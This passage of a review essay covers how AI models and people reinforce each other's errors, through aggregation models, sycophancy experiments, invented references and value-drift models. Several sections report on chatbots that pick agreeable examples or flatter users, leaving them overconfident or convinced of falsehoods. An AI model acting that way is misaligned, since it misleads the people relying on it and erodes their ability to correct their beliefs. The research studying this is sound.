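Beliefs converged in the simulation, but no new evidence was introduced, so it doesn't show whether they would have resisted correction. It also can't show convergence on a falsehood, because the topics were matters of opinion. Real people might behave differently, too. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked six models to imitate 391 people who had read Reddit comments. None of the models reproduced the people's initial views. When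 the models started from their own guesses at those views, none reproduced how the people's beliefs changed either.

### What happened when ChatGPT changed

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models through a free website over about a year. A language model listed the concepts in each conversation, and a clustering program arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on nearby branches. The main measure of diversity is high when two concepts picked at random from users' messages are far apart in the tree. The researchers focused on the 2.5 percent of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion, which they call value-laden.

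In the first analysis, diversity for value-laden concepts fell over time among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5. Both changes were statistically significant. For all concepts together, diversity fell with both models.

They then looked for sudden changes in the trend on the three dates when the website switched to a new model version. A new version that had learned from recent users might repeat their ideas back to them and narrow what they talked about. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three switches. For the last GPT-3.5 switch, however, only one of the five alternative measures showed a clear decline, and one pointed upward.

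A third analysis followed the most active 1 percent of users, comparing each person's messages before and after the switches. It controlled for date, language, conversation length and other differences. Diversity was lower after a switch on all six measures, but the drop was significant on only two, with p-values of 0.030 and 0.035, and neither would remain significant after a standard correction for running six tests. The main measure had a p-value of 0.07.

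The researchers also found that diversity fell with use among heavy users of the site but rose among light users. They suspect some light users left because the answers seemed unhelpful, which would distort the comparison.

A new model version can change what people ask even if it has learned nothing from them. Users will ask fewer political questions if it refuses more of them, and may bring more programming tasks if it writes better code. These changes and the effect of a feedback loop would both begin on the day of the switch, so timing can't distinguish the two explanations. Following the same people rules out a change in who uses the site, but not a change in what they use it for.

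A better test would randomly assign users to one of two versions of a chatbot that differ only in whether the developer trained them on recent conversations. Qiu and colleagues say that AI companies are well placed to run randomised studies, and that outside researchers could use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers. They call their evidence preliminary. People can ask about fewer subjects without believing anything false, so even a clear loss of diversity would show only that users' messages had become more alike.

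### An AI that pools everyone's beliefs

Acemoglu and colleagues, in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, study a population that can go wrong without anyone becoming overconfident. Each person receives one piece of evidence at the start and none later. After that, people repeatedly average the beliefs of those they listen to, and an AI pools beliefs and reports back:

- Training average = a weighted average of everybody's current beliefs
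- AI's new output = ρ × its last output + (1 − ρ) × the training average
- Person's new belief = (1 − β) × the average belief of the people she listens to + β × the AI's last output

The number β measures how much a person relies on the AI, and ρ measures how much of its old output the AI keeps. When ρ is high, the AI updates slowly. Everyone eventually agrees, and the learning gap is the distance between this consensus and the simple average of all the original evidence.

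Even without AI, a group can have more influence on the final belief than its share of the evidence justifies. Suppose a majority group is twice as large as a minority group, and people are five times as likely to be connected to someone in their own group as to someone in the other. The majority holds 67 percent of the evidence but has 76 percent of the influence, because its members keep hearing one another's views.

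Adding an AI can narrow or widen this gap, depending on who relies on it. The next table applies the model's formula to the same two groups. Training weights of 67 percent match the majority's share of the evidence. Fast updating here means ρ = 0.1, and slow updating means ρ = 0.95.

| Majority's influence (ideal: 67%) | Majority relies on AI 5%, minority 90% | Majority 90%, minority 5% |
|---|---|---|
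| No AI | 76% | 76% |
| Fast AI, 67% training weight on the majority | 80% | 62% |
| Fast AI, 30% training weight on the majority | 62% | 43% |
| Slow AI, 67% training weight on the majority | 70% | 66% |

With fast updating, a weight of 67 percent improves the second case but worsens the first. A weight of 30 percent does the reverse. No weight in between improves both, so a developer who doesn't know which group relies more on the AI has no safe choice.

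The general theorem requires training weights to reduce the gap at every level of reliance and across a range of segregation between the groups. A range of weights meets this requirement when ρ is above a threshold given by the theorem, but practically none do below it, where updating is fast.

Slow updating works because the AI's first output is an average of people's original evidence, before they have talked to one another, and a slow AI keeps most of that average. A fast AI replaces it with beliefs that already reflect repetition within groups and the AI's own earlier answers. But the truth in this model never changes. A slow AI that had learned a museum's old closing day would keep giving it long after the day had changed.

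Giving the minority more weight isn't a reliable correction. When both groups rely on the AI equally but only a little, the extra weight helps at moderate levels of segregation. It overcorrects when the groups are well mixed, and it also does harm when they hardly talk to each other.

### Why local AIs do better

Acemoglu and colleagues then consider two topics, each of which only one group knows about from experience. For example, each of two towns might have a museum, and only that town's residents know when it closes. Each topic has a local AI that learns only from the informed group, which relies on it more than the other group does.

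In this setting, the consensus on both topics is better with local AIs than with no AI. Suppose the true value for each topic is 1 and people who know nothing about it start at 0. With the same two groups as before and no AI, people settle at 0.76 on the majority's topic and 0.24 on the minority's. Those values rise to 0.88 and 0.56 if people give 30 percent weight to their own group's AI and 10 percent to the other's, and ρ is 0.5.

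Replacing the local AIs with a single global one makes the outcome worse on at least one topic. The global AI has to use the same training weights for both topics, so weights that favour the group informed about one topic also favour that group on the other, where it is uninformed.

Part of the local AIs' advantage comes from the set-up. The designer of each local AI already knows who is informed, and uninformed people start with a definite belief of 0 instead of admitting that they don't know. A global AI that could recognise who knows what and change its weights by topic would avoid the conflict in the theorem.

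### A chatbot that looks for agreement

One person talking with one chatbot can become certain without good reason. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) consider a user who tells a chatbot her best guess. The chatbot replies with an example that would be typical if her guess were right. She treats the example as a fair sample of the world and updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

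Suppose every user has the same 70 percent prior for Monday as the learners in the earlier museum chain, and guesses Monday with that probability. The chatbot's reply points to the guessed day 90 percent of the time. As in the chain, 66 percent of replies point to Monday and raise a user's belief in it to 95.5 percent, while 34 percent lower it to 20.6 percent. The average belief in Monday is still 0.66 × 0.955 + 0.34 × 0.206 = 0.70.

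The users' average belief can't change because each reply arrives exactly as often as they would predict. The prior stays unchanged in Griffiths and Kalish's chain for the same reason. But individual beliefs do change. After many rounds, about 70 percent of users are nearly certain that the museum closes on Monday and 30 percent are nearly certain that it closes on Tuesday, whichever day it actually closes.

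Batista and Griffiths tested the idea with 557 people, who had to find the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as "increases by 2". In each of three rounds, participants saw a sequence, guessed the rule, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be right. A version of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 supplied the second and third sequences.

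| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| From a list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| No instructions, but told to flatter the user | 11.8% | Not given |
| To fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The researchers had the chatbot choose sequences that fit a person's guess. Every one of these sequences also obeyed the true rule, so the chatbot could mislead people without telling them anything false. Without special instructions, the chatbot had much the same effect as when it was told to look for agreement. Flattery doesn't seem to be the main cause, because people whose chatbot praised them found the rule at least as often as those with the ordinary chatbot.

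The evidence on confidence is stronger than some of the evidence on discovery. The rule was found by 8.4 percent of people who saw sequences that fitted their guess and 14.1 percent of those who saw sequences that contradicted it, which was not a significant difference, but the difference between random sequences and the ordinary chatbot was clear. More people dropped out of the random condition, where 16 percent gave no final confidence rating. Even if the same share had given no final guess and all of them had failed, about 25 percent would still have found the rule. The task was short and had little at stake, so it doesn't show how people would respond when they care about the belief.

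### Does it help to know that the chatbot agrees too much?

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated users who, unlike Batista and Griffiths's user, suspect that the chatbot is choosing agreeable examples. These users follow Bayes' rule and estimate from the chatbot's replies how often it tries to please them. The researchers counted how many users became at least 99 percent sure of a falsehood within 100 rounds.

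A chatbot that always tried to please misled half of the unsuspecting users. Suspicious users were misled much less often, but a chatbot that tried to please in 10 to 50 percent of its replies still misled them more often than an impartial one did. At higher rates, they noticed the pattern and stopped trusting the chatbot. Limiting the chatbot to true statements reduced the risk for unsuspecting users but didn't remove it for either group, since the chatbot could still choose which truths to mention.

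In real conversations, people and chatbots can influence each other. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, analysed chat logs from people who had shown delusional thinking. A model in which the person and the chatbot influenced each other fitted the logs much better than one in which the person was the main driver. People influenced the chatbot strongly but briefly, while its influence on them lasted longer. Because the logs come from people who had already developed delusional beliefs, they don't show how often ordinary users develop them.

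### Three ways to go wrong

The three main models differ in what evidence people get and how they misread it.

| Model | Evidence that enters | Who misreads it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Lock-in Hypothesis* | New observations in every round | Users and the AI, who treat each other's reports as independent | Above the threshold, a fixed error and growing overconfidence |
| *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* | One piece per person, only at the start | People and the AI, who give some groups too much weight | Error, with no measure of confidence |
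| *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* | Some at the start, then examples chosen to fit the user's guess | The user, who takes the examples as a fair sample | Overconfidence, with no change in the average belief |

The error in each model requires some misplaced trust, whereas drift toward a shared prior happens even when learners judge one another's reliability correctly. In the aggregation model, the error lasts because no evidence arrives after the start, so the model can't show whether new evidence would correct it. In the lock-in model, evidence keeps arriving but has less and less influence, and learners can escape the error by putting less trust in beliefs that are repeated back to them. A user of an agreeable chatbot mainly needs examples that don't depend on her guess. In Batista and Griffiths's experiment, just two random sequences lowered people's confidence by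 57 points on average, though most still hadn't found the rule.

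## Which errors are most likely to persist, and what removes them?

How long a false claim lasts depends largely on how often people or models come up with it independently, and on how many further appearances each appearance causes through readers who repeat it and models that learn it. Suppose models invent the same mistake 10 times per generation, and each appearance leads on average to 0.5 appearances in the next generation. The mistake then settles at 10 / (1 − 0.5) = 20 appearances per generation. If each appearance led to 0.9 more, it would settle at 100. In both cases, the mistake would die out if people and models stopped inventing it.

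The first number is high when people and models already lean the same way, because they keep making the same guess. The second falls when readers check a claim before repeating it or when independent sources contradict it, and rises when repetition looks like confirmation. This gives some predictions about factual errors:

| Error | Expected life | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong calculation, proof or computer program | Short, if someone runs a check | One failed check outweighs any number of repetitions |
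| "The museum is open on Mondays", when it is closed | Short | People who act on the claim find a locked door |
| "The museum is closed on Mondays", when it is open | Long | The claim fits what people and models expect, and those who believe it stay away |
| A wrong date for a small museum's archive evening | Long | Few people know the right date, so little text contradicts the wrong one |
| A plausible but false reference or technical term | Long | Readers seldom check it, and each reuse looks like confirmation |

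Known cases can test only part of this table, because errors that disappear within a day or that nobody has noticed rarely become case studies.

### A phrase that means nothing

By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers that contained the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", a technique that doesn't exist. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traced the phrase to two accidents. Software that digitised two papers from the 1950s read across the gap between columns and joined "vegetative" to "electron". Then, in 2017 and 2019, two Iranian papers used the phrase in English captions and abstracts, apparently as a mistranslation of "scanning electron microscopy", because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot.

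Snoswell and colleagues asked language models to complete snippets of the original papers. GPT-3 consistently supplied the nonsense phrase, while the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The phrase also persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The claim that the phrase passed from papers to models is therefore well supported, although the researchers could only infer that Common Crawl was the source.

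The claim that models put the phrase back into papers is conjecture. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who hunts for fraudulent papers, suggested that a model produced the phrase and a network of authors then plagiarised the text (Retraction Watch, 2025). But authors could also have repeated the translation error or copied one another. Nonsense in a paper doesn't prove that a language model wrote it, either. Retraction Watch's *Correction to a retraction highlights tortured phrases have been around longer* points out that authors were replacing standard terms with odd synonyms to hide plagiarism before such models existed. The completion test can't settle the question because it prompts models with a snippet from one of the original papers, which makes the phrase more likely to appear. It would be more informative to ask models how they would image bacteria and count how often they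 use the phrase.

Authors, reviewers and editors all missed the phrase, though any of them could have looked it up. Elsevier, which published one of the papers, at first defended it as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures" and later issued a correction. After a chemist noticed the phrase in 2022, a program that scans 130 million articles a week began to search for it. As with "delve", people began to correct it once they knew what to look for.

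### References to papers that don't exist

An error that is easy to check can persist if few people check it. Anyone can look up a reference in seconds, but *LLM hallucinations in the wild* estimates that four large collections of papers gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025. The paper also reports that when 2,241 biology preprints with suspect references were published in journals, 85 percent of the invented references remained.

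A survey in *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why errors in references persist. Of 94 researchers, 41.5 percent said they paste reference entries into their papers without checking them, and 23 of 30 reviewers said they don't check references thoroughly. Xu and colleagues also examined 56,381 papers from computer science conferences. The most frequently repeated error was a wrong title for a real paper, which appeared in 16 other papers. The error probably came from a website's "cite" button and spread through copying, without a language model.

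Invented references can also recur without copying. Ben Williamson, an academic journal editor, came across a submission citing a 2021 paper under his name, "Education governance and datafication", that he never wrote (Williamson, 2026, *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation*). Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?* summarises a later study of this reference, which found that models predictably combine real authors, journals, dates and keywords to make such references. Two authors who ask a chatbot for sources on the same subject might therefore get the same non-existent paper. Deleting the false entry from databases would reduce copying, but models would keep inventing it unless they looked up their references.

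The evidence for each link in this loop differs:

- **From model to paper:** Invented references became much more common after chatbots spread, especially in fields whose abstracts show more signs of AI writing. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* notes that fraudulent paper mills and changes in journal indexing may have contributed to the rise.
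- **From paper to paper:** A growing number of entries in Google Scholar match no real publication but already appear in other papers' reference lists. Some of these may be repeated inventions instead of copies.
- **From paper to later model:** *LLM hallucinations in the wild* argues that future models will learn these references because developers train on the same papers, but it didn't test any model for this.

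### Translated pages in small languages

Errors should be especially likely to persist in Wikipedia pages that editors translate by machine into a language with little online text. Badhe and colleagues review evidence that models perform much worse in such languages, partly because the programs that divide text into tokens break unfamiliar words into many fragments. Few editors may be able to spot the errors, and a handful of bad pages can make up a noticeable share of what a crawler finds in that language. Machine-written text is also harder to detect outside English, where the detector that Visokay and colleagues used missed most of it.

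The models' weakness in small languages has the most direct evidence of any link in this loop. Unchecked translations presumably contain the resulting errors. Later models may then learn those errors from Wikipedia and pass them to the next translator, but this remains conjecture. A developer could test it by training two copies of a model, one with the translated pages and one without, and asking fluent speakers to compare their output.

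### When no measurement can settle the matter

A sign on the door can correct a mistaken belief about closing days, but no instrument measures whether a moral judgement is right. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, a 2026 paper by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind, models what happens to people's values when everybody has a personal AI assistant. It represents a person's values as a point in space. Another point, the optimum, represents the values that would serve the person best under current social conditions, and it moves as those conditions change.

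The assistant keeps a picture of the user's values and updates it over time. In the simplest version, with one user and one assistant, each step changes two things:

- User's values: a pull of strength α toward the assistant's picture, and a pull of strength w toward the optimum
- Assistant's picture: a pull of strength λ toward the user's current values

If the optimum moves steadily, the assistant's picture ends up 1/λ steps behind the user, so it pulls her back by α/λ. She keeps pace with the optimum when she is (1 + α/λ) / w steps behind it, because its pull is then strong enough to offset the assistant's and also move her forward. The following table uses the paper's default w of 0.05.

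| Assistant's influence (α) | Assistant's learning rate (λ) | User's lag behind the optimum | Assistant's lag behind the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 20 steps | 10 steps |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 40 steps | 10 steps |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 120 steps | 10 steps |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 40 steps | 2 steps |

In the first three rows, the user falls further behind while the gap between her and the assistant stays the same. Tomašev and colleagues assume that people use an assistant less when its picture of them seems wrong. Because the gap doesn't grow, she gets no warning, which they call a trust trap. An assistant that flatters her could make the gap look smaller.

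They also simulated 1,000 users who influence one another. After a sudden change in conditions, users with a strong assistant seemed to be trapped in outdated values, but the simulation ended 120 steps after the change. By the two equations above, the gap between a user and the optimum eventually closes if conditions stay still, so the result is a long delay rather than permanent lock-in. At the default learning rates, the gap halves about every 14 steps without an assistant and about every 90 steps with an assistant whose influence is 0.5. But if a judgement brings no feedback at all, w is zero and nothing in the equations moves the user toward the optimum.

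For moral questions, the model's weakest assumption is that the best values are already given, because people who disagree about a moral question usually disagree about which values are best. The model also measures success by how well someone's values fit their society, so a person who opposed slavery in a society that depended on it would do badly. Tomašev and colleagues say they make no ethical prescriptions and accept that resistance can be morally necessary.

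In one extension, people's values also shape the optimum, as happens when institutions adapt to public opinion. If institutions respond to people as strongly as people respond to conditions, the optimum moves half as fast as it would under outside pressures alone. Adding an assistant with the default settings cuts this from half to a third. The slowdown is harmful if norms are improving, but it could be useful if they are getting worse.

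They propose that the assistant reduce its influence when the user falls behind the optimum and, at the same time, update its picture of her faster. If it only reduced its influence, its outdated picture would pull her back once that influence returned. But to know when to reduce its influence, the assistant would need to know how far she is from the optimum, which nobody can measure for a contested moral question. Updating the picture faster doesn't require that knowledge, and neither does keeping several sources of advice, such as the local AIs in Acemoglu and colleagues' model. These measures can preserve people's ability to change their minds, but they can't determine which view is right.

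### Recording where a claim came from

One remedy for factual errors is to say where a claim came from when passing it on. If the museum visitor's post said "a chatbot told me", readers and developers could treat the closing day as unverified. Scientific references already record the sources of claims, and in a survey by Xu and colleagues, 70 percent of researchers strongly supported automatic checks when authors submit papers.

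Such checks raise many false alarms. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) examined 939 references that a program couldn't verify, attributing 78.5 percent of them to errors in reading the text and classing only 5.1 percent as likely inventions. In *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education papers, 30 of 464 suspicious references were invented. People have to settle the cases that a program can't, and Xu and colleagues needed a team of 16 for about a month to check 2,530 references. Even a real reference may not support the claim attached to it. A record of sources also can't include a chatbot that the writer has forgotten using.

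### Teaching models to discount copies

A record helps only if the next learner uses it. In an October 2026 study, Huang and colleagues trained two models of about 4 billion parameters, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, to use such records. Each training case came in matched versions. One contained a single observation, another added reports that only passed it on, and others added a new observation with or without those reports.

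Ordinary training taught the models the correct probability for some versions. The new method also penalised a model for changing its answer when only relays had been added. When a new observation arrived, the model had to update its answer by the amount Bayes' rule requires, however many relays came before.

The special training reduced errors in responding to new evidence by 41 to 44 percent compared with ordinary training, and reduced drift after eight relays by 89 to 91 percent. The remaining drift was about as large as a move from 50 to 52 or 53 percent. Drift fell even though the models still responded to new evidence. When two reports had the same author and conclusion and differed only in whether they contained a new observation, models with ordinary training responded to them almost identically. After the special training, the difference between the responses to the two reports was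 nearly 80 percent of what it should have been.

Huang and colleagues also simulated a feedback loop in which more people repeated a model's answer when the model was more confident. Over three rounds, the special training reduced average errors by 65 to 91 percent, depending on the model and the measure. But a formula decided how many of the simulated people repeated the answer, and none of them misunderstood it, rephrased it or left out the source. The models also received a correct record of where each report came from, which someone would first have to reconstruct on the open web. Discounting can also go too far, as it did in Shao and colleagues' tests.

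### Dated archives and detectors

Archives of text from before chatbots can help at the step where models learn from text. They are free of chatbots' influence, and they let researchers date an error. The papers from 2017 and 2019, for example, show that "vegetative electron microscopy" was in use before ChatGPT. But one source of that phrase was a faulty scan of an archive, so developers also need the original page images to correct mistakes in the digital text. Archives also have gaps, and Badhe and colleagues note that models do worse on the history of regions whose records were digitised late or unevenly.

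Detectors work at the same step by finding machine-written text so that developers can leave it out. Word counts like those for biomedical papers estimate how common such text is, but can't show which papers contain it.

*SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) tries to find the affected parts of a collection. The program measures vocabulary variety, the frequency of rare word sequences, and how much the text's predictability varies across three small models. It compares the results with text from before generative AI, so this remedy depends on archives of such text. A simple threshold meant to flag 5 percent of clean texts flagged 21 percent in three of six subject areas. Better calibration lowered the rate to between 4 and 7 percent, though most of these texts came from templates.

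Removing what the program flagged brought no benefit in a very small test. Myakala and colleagues mixed eight invented facts into a collection of mostly synthetic text, and a model learned seven or eight of them without any filtering. After they removed the most suspicious three-quarters of the collection, it learned only five or six, because the filter had deleted some of the facts. The test was too easy to show whether filtering could ever help, but it shows that excessive filtering can delete useful text. Removing every text with a known error can do the same. Snoswell and colleagues point out that a filter for "vegetative electron microscopy" would also delete the articles that explain the mistake.

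### Paying someone to look

New observations bring knowledge of the world into the start of the loop. To correct a museum's listed closing day, for example, a developer would have to pay someone to visit the museum, not just to write about it. A dated photograph of the museum's sign would be better evidence than more text.

The main limit on removing errors is cost, since facts keep changing and a model covers millions of them. The money would help most if spent on claims that fit everyone's expectations, have few independent sources and give believers no reason to check. A developer could look for such claims by tracing which statements in the training data come from a single source, though this requires a record of where each statement came from.

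The model must also give the observation enough weight. If a thousand posts give Monday as the closing day and one photograph shows Tuesday, a model that learns mainly from frequency will still answer "Monday". The developer has to either label the photograph as direct evidence and train the model to give such evidence more weight, or let the model look up the photograph when someone asks.
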